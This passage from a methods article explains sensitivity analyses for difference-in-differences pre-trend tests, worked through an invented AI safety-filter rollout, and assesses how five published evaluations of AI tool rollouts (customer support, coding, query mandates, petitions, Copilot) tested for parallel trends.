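Severity here is either the largest monthly violation or the average size of the monthly violations (measures in between are also possible). When severity exceeds the threshold, the assumption sets no limit at all on what happens after launch. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the measure of severity and the threshold in advance, using knowledge of the setting.
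2. Estimate the severity before launch. If it reaches the threshold, stop and report no effect estimate.
3. Otherwise, report the estimate ± (κ × estimated severity + an allowance for sampling error).

The multiplier κ converts a monthly violation into the largest possible bias in the average effect. Suppose there are three months after launch. If the waves move apart in month 1, the shift stays in the data for all three months, while a shift in month 2 affects two of them and one in month 3 affects only the last. Under the maximum measure, each shift can be as large as the severity S, so the bias is at most

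(3 + 2 + 1)/3 × S = 2S.

Under the average measure, the three shifts can add up to 3S, so the bias is 3S in the worst case, when they all happen in month 1. The average measure has the larger multiplier but often the smaller severity. If the monthly violations before launch were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the bias limit would be 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 under the maximum measure and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 under the average.

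The rollout with coefficients of +0.9 and −3.0 has one month on each side, so κ is 1. Suppose the company sets the threshold at 1.5. The estimated severity of 0.9 is below that, so the company goes on to the interval. The allowance for sampling error has to cover errors in both the effect and the severity, and for two estimates with standard errors of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, it comes to 3.40. The interval is

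−3.0 ± (0.9 + 3.40), or about −7.3 to 1.3.

With a threshold of 0.5, the company would have reported nothing.

Unlike the conventional interval, these intervals are designed for use after a test. In large samples, 95% of them contain the true effect among the studies that pass, if the assumption holds and the true severity is not too close to the threshold. With a standard error of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, a study with a true violation of 2 would still pass about 31% of the time. With 25 times as many conversations, that falls to 0.6%.

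Conditional extrapolation needs a test because it gives a limit only below the threshold, so an evaluator cannot calculate an interval without first finding out which side of the threshold the data are on. The other methods do not need a test. Parallel trends is an assumption about the months after launch, so strictly speaking, the earlier months have no bearing on it. The relative-magnitude restriction uses the earlier months but gives a limit whatever they show. Mikhaeil and Harshaw think many researchers already have conditional extrapolation in mind when they run a pre-trend test. These researchers have a reason to expect similar trends, and a large earlier divergence would show that the reason was wrong.

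The test can check only the "if" part of the assumption, because the rest concerns wave 1's rate without the filter, which is unobserved. Mikhaeil and Harshaw accept that their assumption is no easier to verify than parallel trends, and that an evaluator who runs the test still has to think about anticipation and about why the treatment started when it did. They suggest repeating the calculation with increasing factors by which the severity after launch may exceed the severity before it, and reporting the factor at which the interval first includes zero.

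Their main illustration comes from Vietnam, which abolished elected district councils in ten provinces in 2009 as a pilot. Researchers compared public services there with services elsewhere in 2008 and 2010, and had data from 2006 with which to check earlier trends. Mikhaeil and Harshaw set the threshold at half the overall level of each outcome:

| Outcome | Violation before the pilot | Result |
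|---|---|---|
| Education and cultural programmes | Close to zero, but imprecise | Passes, and the interval includes zero |
| Tap water as the main source of drinking water | Larger, but more precise | Passes, and the interval includes zero |
| Agricultural extension centre | Above the threshold | Fails, so no effect is reported |

Both reported intervals are wider than the conventional ones. The same comparison of districts passed for two outcomes and failed for the third, so a comparison that works for insults may not work for dangerous instructions. The threshold of half the level is lenient, though, since it would be 10 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations for a filter with a baseline of 20.

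Whether a comparison passes can depend on how the evaluator measures the violation. Mikhaeil and Harshaw also compare Virginia, which passed a law in 1989 giving people the right to carry guns, with Maryland, using real state crime rates and simulated county data. For assaults, the comparison passed when they averaged the changes from year to year and set the threshold at a fifth of the average rate. It failed when they took the largest gap relative to 1988 and set the threshold at half the average rate. A slow drift looks small from one period to the next but builds up over time, so a drift of 0.9 a month adds up to 4.5 over five months. Evaluators who use month-to-month changes therefore need a much lower threshold.

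The method is so far limited to a single launch date. A company that deploys in several waves could apply it to each wave separately, but the proofs do not cover an average across waves.

### When the comparison wave changes course

All these methods use the months before launch as their benchmark, so they miss a sudden change in wave 2 afterwards. Suppose both waves have a steady rate of 20 before launch. In one rollout, wave 1's rate falls to 17 in month 1 and wave 2's stays at 20. In the other, wave 1's rate stays at 20, but wave 2's rises to 23 because a model upgrade makes its chatbot more compliant.

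| | Wave 1 falls | Wave 2 rises |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 in months −1, 0 and 1 | 20, 20, 17 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Wave 2 in months −1, 0 and 1 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 23 |
| Difference-in-differences | −3 | −3 |
| Relative-magnitude range, M = 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Discordance range, M = 1 | −3 | −6 to 0 |

The second result depends on which waves received the upgrade. If both waves received it and it would have had the same effect in each, the filter prevented 3 harmful replies that the new model would otherwise have produced. If only wave 2 received it, the filter had no effect. In both cases, trends before launch were exactly parallel, so the relative-magnitude range doesn't widen.

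Leavitt proposes a discordance analysis to expose this dependence. Difference-in-differences uses wave 2's change after launch to stand in for the change that wave 1 would have had without the filter. There are other candidates, such as wave 1's own change in an earlier month, or wave 2's. Discordance is the distance between wave 2's change after launch and one of these alternatives, and Leavitt limits the error to a multiple of the largest:

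|error| ≤ M × largest |earlier change in either wave − wave 2's change after launch|.

In the upgrade example, wave 2's change after launch is +3 and all the earlier changes are 0. The largest discordance is 3, so M = 1 gives a range of −6 to 0.

The coefficients alone aren't enough for this calculation. With the estimates of +0.9 and −3.0, suppose wave 2's rate was steady before launch, so that wave 1's own earlier change was −0.9. If wave 2's rate also stayed steady after launch, the largest discordance is 0.9 and the range is −3.9 to −2.1, as before. If it rose by 2 in month 1 while wave 1's fell by 1, the discordance is 2.9 and the range is −5.9 to −0.1. An event-study plot would look the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish each wave's average rates alongside it.

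Leavitt applies both kinds of limit to voting in apartheid South Africa. In the mid-1970s, the supply of mine workers from Malawi and Mozambique fell sharply, and mines hired more Black South Africans in their place. Leavitt asks whether this increased white voters' support for parties to the right of the government, using data from 153 electoral districts, 14 of which had gold mines. These parties' vote share rose by 21.8 percentage points in mining districts and 11.3 in the others, so the estimated effect is about 11 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 15.

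Before the shock, the change from one election to the next never differed between the two groups by more than about 3 points. But the rise of 11.3 points in the comparison districts was unlike any earlier change. In the previous election period, the vote share in mining districts had fallen by 3.5 points. If that fall had continued, the effect would be 25 points instead of 11.

| Breakdown value of M | Before sampling error | With sampling error |
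|---|---|---|
| Limit based on earlier differences in trends | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Limit based on discordance | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Parallel trends may hold even though the breakdown value here is low. The Soweto uprising of 1976, a mass protest against apartheid, may have frightened white voters everywhere, in which case the other districts were a good guide to what would have happened in the mining ones. Leavitt separates how plausible the assumption is from how much the conclusion depends on it. Even a properly randomised rollout would look fragile by this measure if something changed every wave's rate at launch, but that would be no reason to distrust the rollout.

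An evaluator cannot tell from outcome data whether a shock hit both waves or only wave 2, but can often tell from the company's release log. A large discordance is therefore most useful as a reason to find out what happened to the comparison wave. If nobody can explain the discordance, the evaluator should report the wide range.

When periods differ in length, Leavitt suggests dividing changes by the time elapsed before comparing them. Without this adjustment, if both waves improve by 1 every month, wave 2's change over three months is −3 and each earlier monthly change is −1, so the discordance is 2 even though the trends are parallel.

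### Allowing for anticipation as well

Drift and anticipation can look the same before launch, so Fenaroli allows for any mixture of the two. Let *a* be the anticipation effect in month 0, and suppose there was none in month −1. In the worked case, the gap between the waves changed by −0.9 before launch, so the part due to drift is −0.9 − *a*. The relative-magnitude restriction then applies to that part alone:

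effect = −3.0 + *a* ± M × |−0.9 − *a*|.

| Anticipation effect in month 0 | Drift before launch | Effect with M = 1 | Breakdown value of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0 | −3.9 | None |
| −0.45 | −0.45 | −3.9 to −3.0 | 7.7 |
| 0 | −0.9 | −3.9 to −2.1 | 3.3 |
| +0.5 | −1.4 | −3.9 to −1.1 | 1.8 |

These figures leave out sampling error. A negative anticipation effect means customers cleaned up their instructions as soon as they heard about the filter. Assuming this happened narrows the range, because it leaves less drift to carry forward. A positive effect could mean that users rushed to get harmful material while they still could. In that case, the true drift was larger than it looked, and the evidence for the filter is weaker.

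Knowing the announcement date helps to choose between the rows. Anticipation is impossible before the announcement, so any difference in trends before then must be drift. Suppose the company announced the filter at the end of month −1, and the gap had changed by 0.4 between months −2 and −1. If drift in month 0 was at most 0.4 in either direction, the anticipation effect was between −0.9 − 0.4 = −1.3 and −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5. With M = 1, the filter's effect lies between −4.7 and −3.1.

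Fenaroli applies this to Medicare Part D, which added prescription drugs to the American health insurance programme for older people. Congress passed it in 2003 and coverage began in 2006, so people could put off buying drugs until they were covered. The estimated rise in drug spending is less robust when the analysis allows for this than when it assumes no anticipation. The conclusion that spending rose still holds as long as trends differed by no more after 2006 than before.

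The method's main weakness is that the evaluator has to know when people found out. If the news leaked before the official announcement, early anticipation would look like drift. The method also assumes that the comparison customers did not react early, so a held-out group is safer.

### Measuring the confounder

Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, use a second variable to estimate the violation of equal trends. According to Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation*, the confounder must affect this variable in much the same way as it affects the outcome, and the treatment must not affect the variable.

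Suppose public interest in some harmful topic may be fading faster in wave 1's countries than in wave 2's. The number of harmful requests might then serve as the second variable, since the filter acts only on replies. In the month before launch, wave 1's harmful requests fell by 3 per 10,000 conversations relative to wave 2's, and its harmful replies fell by 0.9, or 0.3 per request. If requests fell by a further 4 in month 1, fading interest would account for 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 of the 3.0 fall in harmful replies, leaving an effect of −3.0 + 1.2 = −1.8.

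This correction doesn't assume that the drift continues at the same pace, so it can handle a confounder that speeds up after launch. But the ratio of 0.3 comes from an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of 1, so the true ratio could easily be close to zero or three times as large. A confounder that moved both variables strongly before launch is much easier to correct for. The evaluator also needs a variable that the filter doesn't affect. If the filter discourages people from asking, requests fall, and the evaluator subtracts part of the filter's real benefit.

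When no such variable exists, an evaluator can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would need to be. Bach and colleagues assume that trends would be parallel after adjusting for the measured characteristics and one or more unmeasured ones. They then calculate how large the bias could be, based on how much the unmeasured characteristics would add to predictions of who got the treatment and of how the outcome changed. To judge what is realistic, the evaluator can leave out a measured characteristic, such as a customer's industry, and see how much explanatory power is lost. The method works even without a second month of pre-launch data. It is better suited to hidden differences between customers that existed before launch than to an upgrade that happens to arrive on launch day.

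### Choosing a method for the threat

The choice should depend first on how the company ordered the waves and what else changed at the time, and second on the pre-launch coefficients, because several different causes could produce the same +0.9.

| Main threat | Suitable method | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shocks that hit one wave harder | Relative-magnitude limits | A shock after launch unlike any before it |
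| Steady improvement in one wave | Smoothness limits, or an extended trend | A change of pace at launch |
| Doubt about whether the waves are comparable at all | Conditional extrapolation, with its test | Severity close to the threshold, or a threshold chosen after seeing the data |
| A change in the comparison wave at launch | Discordance limits and a check of the release log | Treating a wide range as proof of bias |
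| Customers who knew the filter was coming | Joint limits on anticipation and drift | An uncertain announcement date |
| A known confounder with a measurable trace | A second variable that the filter doesn't affect | A weak link to the confounder before launch |
| A hidden trait that influenced the order | Limits on the confounder's strength | A confounder that first appears after launch |

No row covers a launch prompted by a spike in incidents. In that case, extending the trend can make the estimate worse. If wave 1's rate had jumped from 20 to 24 by chance in month 0 and then returned to 20, a straight line would have predicted 28 for month 1. A useless filter would then have appeared to prevent 8 harmful replies, compared with 4 under the conventional estimate. A better approach is to estimate how quickly earlier spikes faded, using months that the company did not consult when it chose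 the wave.

More than one threat is often realistic, so an evaluator can report two or three of these analyses, as long as the plan names them before the results are in and the report includes them all. Choosing the narrowest range afterwards is like searching for a favourable comparison group. For the same reason, the evaluator should report the chosen analysis whether or not the pre-trend test passes. The exception is conditional extrapolation, where the test is part of the method and the intervals account for it.

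In the worked case, a company that suspects steady improvement in wave 1 should report an effect of −2.1 with an interval from −5.5 to 1.3. It can't yet say that the filter works. If it has kept older records, it could fit the trend to six pre-launch months instead of two, which would cut the margin of error from 3.4 to 1.9 if the drift was steady.

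## How published evaluations of AI rollouts have used the test

The error in the invented example's estimate is known because the drift is known. In a real evaluation nobody knows the drift, so readers have to judge the comparison from what the researchers publish. In four recent studies, an AI tool or a rule about using one reached different groups on different dates, and the researchers used earlier trends to support the comparison. A fifth study didn't need that support because it assigned access by lottery. None of the five evaluates a safety measure, but someone evaluating a safety filter would face the same problems.

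### Who went first, and why

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an assistant that suggests replies to customer-support agents at a large American software company. Agents needed a three-hour training session to get access, only two people ran the sessions, and the company stopped adding agents when it reached the limit in its contract. These constraints determined how many agents could start, but managers chose which ones and in what order. They tried to spread each team over several sessions so that customers would not have to wait. Agents who eventually got the assistant solved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it.

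*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where developers chose when to start using an AI coding tool. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits to the company's software.) The goal applied to everyone from the same day, so it offers no comparison group. He and colleagues therefore compare developers who had started using the tool with those who had not. Early adopters already produced nearly two standard deviations more than other developers.

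*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The company halved the target in July 2025 after complaints. Branches adopted the change at different times because headquarters announced it in an unclear memo instead of a formal notice. Of the 42 branches studied, 19 applied the lower target at once, eight followed between August and December, and 15 kept enforcing the old one.

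*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studies the petition site Change.org, which launched its AI writing tool country by country. Writers in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before writers in Australia. The site had tried the tool on some users during the 26 weeks before 2 October, and the researchers leave those weeks out of their main estimates because they don't know which users had it.

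*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Each of 66 firms recruited at least twice as many workers as it had trial licences, then drew lots to allocate them.

| Study | Units | History before launch | Main estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
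| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 agents | Up to 10 months in the event-study plot | +0.30 problems solved an hour | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| He and colleagues | 564 developers, 113 of whom never adopted | 6 months in the plot, the earliest pooled with all months before it | +22% pull requests | Not given (p < 0.001) |
| Gong and colleagues | 42 branches | 4 months for the first wave | −28.7 queries a month | −42.9 to −16.9 |
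| Corpus and colleagues | 4 countries, about 279,000 petitions | 65 weeks | +54 words per petition | 47 to 60 |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 workers | At least 4 months | −1.29 hours of email a week | −1.66 to −0.92 |

The intervals in the first and last rows were calculated from the published standard errors. All five main estimates come from difference-in-differences. He et al. also report estimates from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

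### The drift that would explain each result

One way to judge a passed pre-trend test is to work out how fast the groups would have had to diverge to produce the whole reported effect, and whether the test would have detected that divergence. The published standard errors make this possible, roughly, for two of the studies.

Take sales at the medical-device company, which rose by 7% under the lower target (95% interval 1% to 14%). The first branches to switch have four months of data before July and six from July on. The middle of the second period is five months after the middle of the first, so a drift of 7/5 = 1.4% a month would account for the entire gain. If monthly errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the effect is

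σ × √(1/4 + 1/6) = 3%,

which makes σ about 4.6%. The slope over the four earlier months then has a standard error of σ/√5, or 2.1%. A test of that slope would detect a drift of 1.4% only 10% of the time.

The same calculation for other results gives:

| Result | Reported effect | Drift that would produce all of it | Chance of detecting that drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of petitions | +54 words | 0.84 words a week | Almost 100% |
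| Share of petitions that get a comment | −2.5 percentage points | 0.04 points a week | 18% |
| Queries per employee | −28.7 a month | 5.7 more each month | 30% |
| Sales per employee | +7% | 1.4% a month | 10% |

These figures assume that each rollout had a single launch date and that the reported standard errors are correct. Slow swings in the data would change the figures. Even so, the first two rows come from the same countries and weeks, and passing the test is much stronger evidence for one than for the other. A drift large enough to explain the longer petitions would have added 54 words over the 65 weeks before the trial period, when the median petition had 110 words. That drift would have been hard to miss, and Corpus and colleagues report that earlier trends were parallel.

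Their conclusion about comments is less well supported. They find no evidence that the tool helped petitions attract support, and the interval for the share that receive a comment within 30 days runs from −6.4 to +1.3 points. If trends were parallel, the interval excludes a gain of more than 1.3 points. But a slow relative decline in the three countries could hide a larger gain, and it would have had time to build up over the long gap between the earlier period and the launch. A reader could be sure that drift shifted the estimate by no more than 2 points only if the interval for the earlier slope stayed within 0.03 points a week of zero.

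The estimated effect also depends on the reference week. The share of petitions with a comment fell by 2.5 points relative to the average of the whole earlier period, but by about 5 points in most weeks relative to the last week before the trial period. The share must have been unusually high in the three countries relative to Australia in that last week, so the weekly plot makes the tool look more harmful than the overall estimate does.

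For queries at the medical-device company, the pre-trend test is less persuasive than the way employees' monthly totals cluster at their target. Employees tended to stop as soon as they met it. Gong and colleagues show that the totals cluster near 200 in each branch until that branch switches, after which the cluster moves toward 100. A gradual loss of interest in AI would not move the cluster from one round number to another on each branch's own switch date. A real fall in queries is therefore very likely, even though a slope test would have had only a 30% chance of detecting a drift of the same size.

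It is less certain which queries disappeared. Repeated or off-task queries made up 26.0 of the 28.7 lost each month (about 90%). When Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own straight-line trend, they made up 23.3 of the 32.0 lost (73%). The estimated loss of useful queries grows from 2.7 to 8.7 a month and becomes significant at the 10% level. These figures aren't necessarily better, because trend lines fitted through the months after the switch can absorb part of a real effect. But the claim that employees kept nearly all their useful queries depends much more on the assumed trends than the claim that they sent fewer queries overall does.

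In the customer-support study, agents' productivity jumped in their first month with the assistant, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level. This is some evidence against a steady drift, which would have started small and kept growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar pattern with the conventional regression, so the jump isn't the artefact of mismatched reference months that Roth found in some software.

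Drift could still account for part of the estimated effect. With ten months before access and six after, a drift of 0.04 problems an hour each month would produce all of the estimated 0.30. Agents who never got the assistant improved about twice that fast as they gained experience, from roughly 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months. If managers had favoured newcomers when giving access, ordinary learning could have looked like an effect of the assistant. The researchers guard against this by comparing agents with the same number of months on the job, which lowers the estimate from 0.37 to 0.30. Managers may still have favoured agents who were learning faster than others with the same experience. The slope before access, with its confidence interval, would show how much this could matter. If the slope were at most 0.01 a month, drift could explain no more than 0.08 of the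 0.30.

### A pass when the estimates disagree

He et al. report the clearest formal pass of the pre-trend test. None of the coefficients before adoption is significant, and a joint test gives a p-value of 0.28. These coefficients range from −0.01 to +0.12 in log output, where 0.10 is a difference of about 10%.

Since the coefficient of 0.12 was not significant, its standard error must have been at least 0.12/1.96 = 0.061. A test of that month alone would therefore have 80% power only against a gap of 2.80 × 0.061 = 0.17 or more. How worrying that is depends on which estimate of the effect one believes:

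| Method | Estimated effect on log output |
|---|---|
| Regression with one shift for the months after the mandate | 0.35 |
| Regression with a separate level for every calendar month | 0.20 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Prediction method of Borusyak and colleagues | 0.13 (significant only at the 10% level) |

A gap of 0.17 is half of the first estimate and larger than either of the last two. He and colleagues attribute the spread in estimates to the comparison group. By early 2026 nearly every developer had adopted AI, and the output of the few who had not was rising too. The last two methods use those few for comparison, so they count more of the rise as a general change over time and less as an effect of AI.

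The reference month may also contribute. Most of the earlier coefficients seem to be at or above zero, which would mean adopters' relative output was a little low in the month before they started. Measuring from the average of the earlier months would cut the first-month effect of 0.24 by up to 0.12. The prediction method, which uses all the earlier months, gives an estimate of 0.13 for that effect.

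He and colleagues acknowledge that the flat earlier trend "supports but cannot establish" parallel trends, and that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The most useful addition would be a sensitivity analysis of their preferred estimate of 0.20, showing how large the divergence in trends after adoption would have to be, relative to divergences before it, for the estimate's interval to reach zero. The two smallest estimates don't need this analysis, since their 95% intervals already include zero.

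### Whose history the test covers

A pre-trend test can pass when all users are pooled but fail for the users who produce most of the effect. He and colleagues ran the test separately for light, average and heavy users of AI. It passed for light and average users (p = 0.68 and 0.52) but failed for heavy users (p < 0.001), whose output roughly tripled in the months after adoption. The heavy users' coefficients before adoption vary between −0.7 and +0.6 on a log scale, where a difference of 0.7 is a factor of two.

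The swings don't rise steadily toward adoption, so they don't look like the drifting filter. He and colleagues also grouped developers by how much they used AI afterward, so a developer could end up in the heavy-use group just for being productive. The researchers treat these results as descriptive. The overall p-value of 0.28 still gives little reassurance about estimates of what intensive AI use does.

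The adoption dates are also imperfect. The tool logs date adoption to a developer's first month of AI use, but 87 of the 451 adopters had an earlier pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. The label also appears on pull requests from 36 of the 113 developers counted as never adopting. Some "before" months therefore include AI use, which could create a false pre-trend or hide a real one. With corrected dates, the largest estimate in the table above rises from 0.35 to 0.41. Repeating the pre-trend test with those dates would show whether the data still pass.

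In the customer-support study, the agents who gained most were new, so they have the least data from before they got the assistant. Agents who had been in the job for less than a month when they got it solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. The plot's figures for ten months before access can include only agents who had already been in the job that long when they got the assistant, and about 300 agents who used it have no data from before they got it. The earliest months in the plot therefore mainly describe the agents whom the assistant helped least. Separate plots by length of service, with the number of agents behind each point, would show how far the test covers newer agents.

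The medical-device company's history covers only four unusual months, March to June. The 200-query target took effect after March. The share of employees who had tried the assistant rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 46% at the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. Similar trends in those months show that the branches took up the assistant at a similar pace under pressure to use it. They are weaker evidence of how usage would have developed once the novelty had worn off.

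Gong and colleagues also tested whether a branch's earlier characteristics predicted when it would switch, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.67). Like a pre-trend test, this test can miss a real relationship when the sample is small. Before July, employees in branches that later switched sent an average of 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in branches that never did. With so few branches, the standard error of that difference is about 17, so the comparison had 80% power only if the true difference was at least 47 queries a month.

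Ghanem and colleagues' formula implies that the estimated fall in queries would be too large by about 10, a third of the reported effect, if half of the 21-query gap would have disappeared anyway. The pile moved from 200 to 100, which shows that the target mattered but doesn't rule out an error of that size.

### Events on the launch date

The other changes that may have begun at launch also differ by study. A developer who starts using AI may decide in the same month to work longer hours, or to split work into smaller pieces, to reach the company's goal. He et al. checked for both. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the total gain. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller.

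Brynjolfsson and colleagues worried that managers might have chosen agents to receive the assistant after an especially good or bad spell. They plotted productivity separately for agents with low, middling and high earlier performance. It rose in all three groups after agents got access, with no sign that the best and worst were returning to normal. They also replaced each agent's starting date with the date when the assistant first reached the agent's team, so that managers' choices of individuals would not affect the estimate. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour. It still assumes that, without the assistant, productivity on teams that started earlier would have changed in the same way as on the other teams.

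The company had run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which could have settled much of this. But the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, though a list would have been easy to keep. They could identify 22 agents who received the assistant and had to compare them with all colleagues who lacked it, including many who were never part of the pilot. The effects were similar to the main ones, but randomisation no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike.

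The weak point of the Change.org study is that its main analysis uses Australia as the only comparison country, so anything that affected Australian petitions during those eleven weeks becomes part of the estimate. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, twelve days after the launch elsewhere, which may have changed what people petitioned about or how readily they commented. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they added India and New Zealand as comparison countries, which helps, although New Zealand held a general election on the same day as the referendum.

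The intervals may also be too narrow. The site launched the tool by country, so clustering by country would give four clusters and 3 degrees of freedom. The tests that Corpus and colleagues report have 17, so they apparently use a smaller unit and may not fully account for events that affect a whole country for weeks. The effect on petition length is so large that wider intervals would probably not change the conclusion.

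One of their outcomes, the number of people writing petitions, failed the pre-trend test because it had followed different paths in Australia and the other countries. They dropped difference-inferences for it and instead compared participation with a statistical forecast of what it would have been without the tool. The estimated change was −354 users, with a 95% interval from −2,167 to 1,263. They describe participation as unchanged, but the interval also includes a sizeable fall.

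The failure also matters for the other outcomes. If the number of writers was changing differently across countries, the kinds of people writing may have been changing too, which could affect how many comments petitions receive. To check, Corpus and colleagues looked at people who wrote more than one petition. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25% between the first and second petitions for people who gained access to the tool in between, and by 17% for people who wrote both before the tool existed.

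Only the first fall is statistically significant, and Corpus and colleagues take this as support for their main finding. That support depends on whether the two falls differ. The ratio of the two odds ratios is 0.91, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 1.16, so the data are consistent with no difference. The same writers' second petitions did become much longer when they gained access, which supports the finding about length.

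### What the lottery supplied

Because the firms randomized the rollout, Dillon and colleagues did not have to argue that trends would have been parallel. They used the months before the rollout only to make the estimate more precise.

Before launch, the workers assigned to Copilot spent 11.58 hours a week on email, and the others spent 11.73. In the customer-support study, a gap like that could reflect how managers chose workers. Here random assignment produced the gap, and subtracting it removes a 0.15-hour advantage for the Copilot group. After launch, that group's email time fell by 1.29 hours a week, starting in the first month.

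The researchers publish a table comparing the two groups on 25 pre-launch measures instead of a pre-trend test. The two lowest p-values are both 0.05, about what chance would produce among 25 measures. They left out two firms that did not carry out the randomisation.

The lottery also makes a result of no effect easier to interpret, because it rules out systematic drift between the groups. In the petition study, such drift could have hidden a real gain. Workers used Copilot to summarise meetings more than for anything else, but their time in meetings did not fall. The estimate is an increase of 0.08 hours a week, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.17, which excludes an average saving of more than about a minute a week.

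Some workers in the control group obtained Copilot licences anyway, so the measured effect of being assigned a licence is smaller than the effect of having one. Workers with a licence used Copilot in only 41% of weeks on average. The researchers estimate that regular users saved 3.6 hours of email a week, but that figure holds only if a licence affected email solely through regular use. Few colleagues had access during the trial, so the results may not apply to a firm where everyone does.

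### What the researchers chose to report

All four studies without a lottery include an event-study plot, but they summarise it differently. He and colleagues give the range of the pre-rollout coefficients and a joint p-value. Gong and colleagues describe their pre-rollout coefficients as small, with no visible trend in sales, and let readers judge from the chart. Corpus and colleagues draw simultaneous confidence bands over the whole plot.

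The most common extra check is to use a different estimator. Brynjolfsson and colleagues try four alternatives to their event-study method, and He and colleagues and Gong and colleagues also use methods designed for rollouts in several waves. All of these methods assume parallel trends, so the same difference in trends can bias all of them, even when their estimates agree.

Some of the checks do relax that assumption, such as the branch-specific trends in Gong and colleagues' study and the forecast of participation on Change.org. Neither the appendix in which He and colleagues defend their comparison nor the robustness checks of Gong and colleagues include a power calculation, an equivalence test or an explicit limit on how far trends may have diverged.

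There is less reason to suspect that these researchers reported only results that passed the test. He and colleagues published the failed test for heavy users. Corpus and colleagues published the failed test for participation and had registered their main analysis in advance. Drift is therefore a bigger worry in these studies than pre-test bias.

The figures that would do most to resolve the remaining doubts are specific to each case:

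| Study | Main doubt about trends | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Managers may have favoured agents who were learning quickly | The slope before access, with its interval, for agents with different lengths of service |
| He and colleagues | The test could have missed a gap as large as the smaller estimates | A sensitivity analysis of the preferred estimate, using the corrected adoption dates |
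| Gong and colleagues | A modest drift in sales could explain the whole gain | The number of sales branches that switched in each month, and the interval for their earlier slope |
| Corpus and colleagues | A slow decline could hide a gain in comments | The interval for the earlier slope in comments, allowing for shocks to whole countries |

The third row matters because only eight branches supply sales data. Gong and colleagues shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times and found that the real estimate was far in the tail of the shuffled estimates. But if four of the eight had switched on a single date, there would be only 70 distinct ways to assign them, and 1,000 shuffles would just repeat those. The estimate also stays close to 7% when they leave out any one branch, so no single branch produced it. This check doesn't show that sales at the branches that switched would otherwise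 have followed the same trend as at the rest.

Reporting most of these figures would require no new data. He and colleagues cannot share the company's records, for example, but they could publish a table of the pre-launch and post-launch coefficients with their variances and covariances, which would reveal nothing about any developer. Readers could then calculate the power of the test and the effect of a continuing drift from it.
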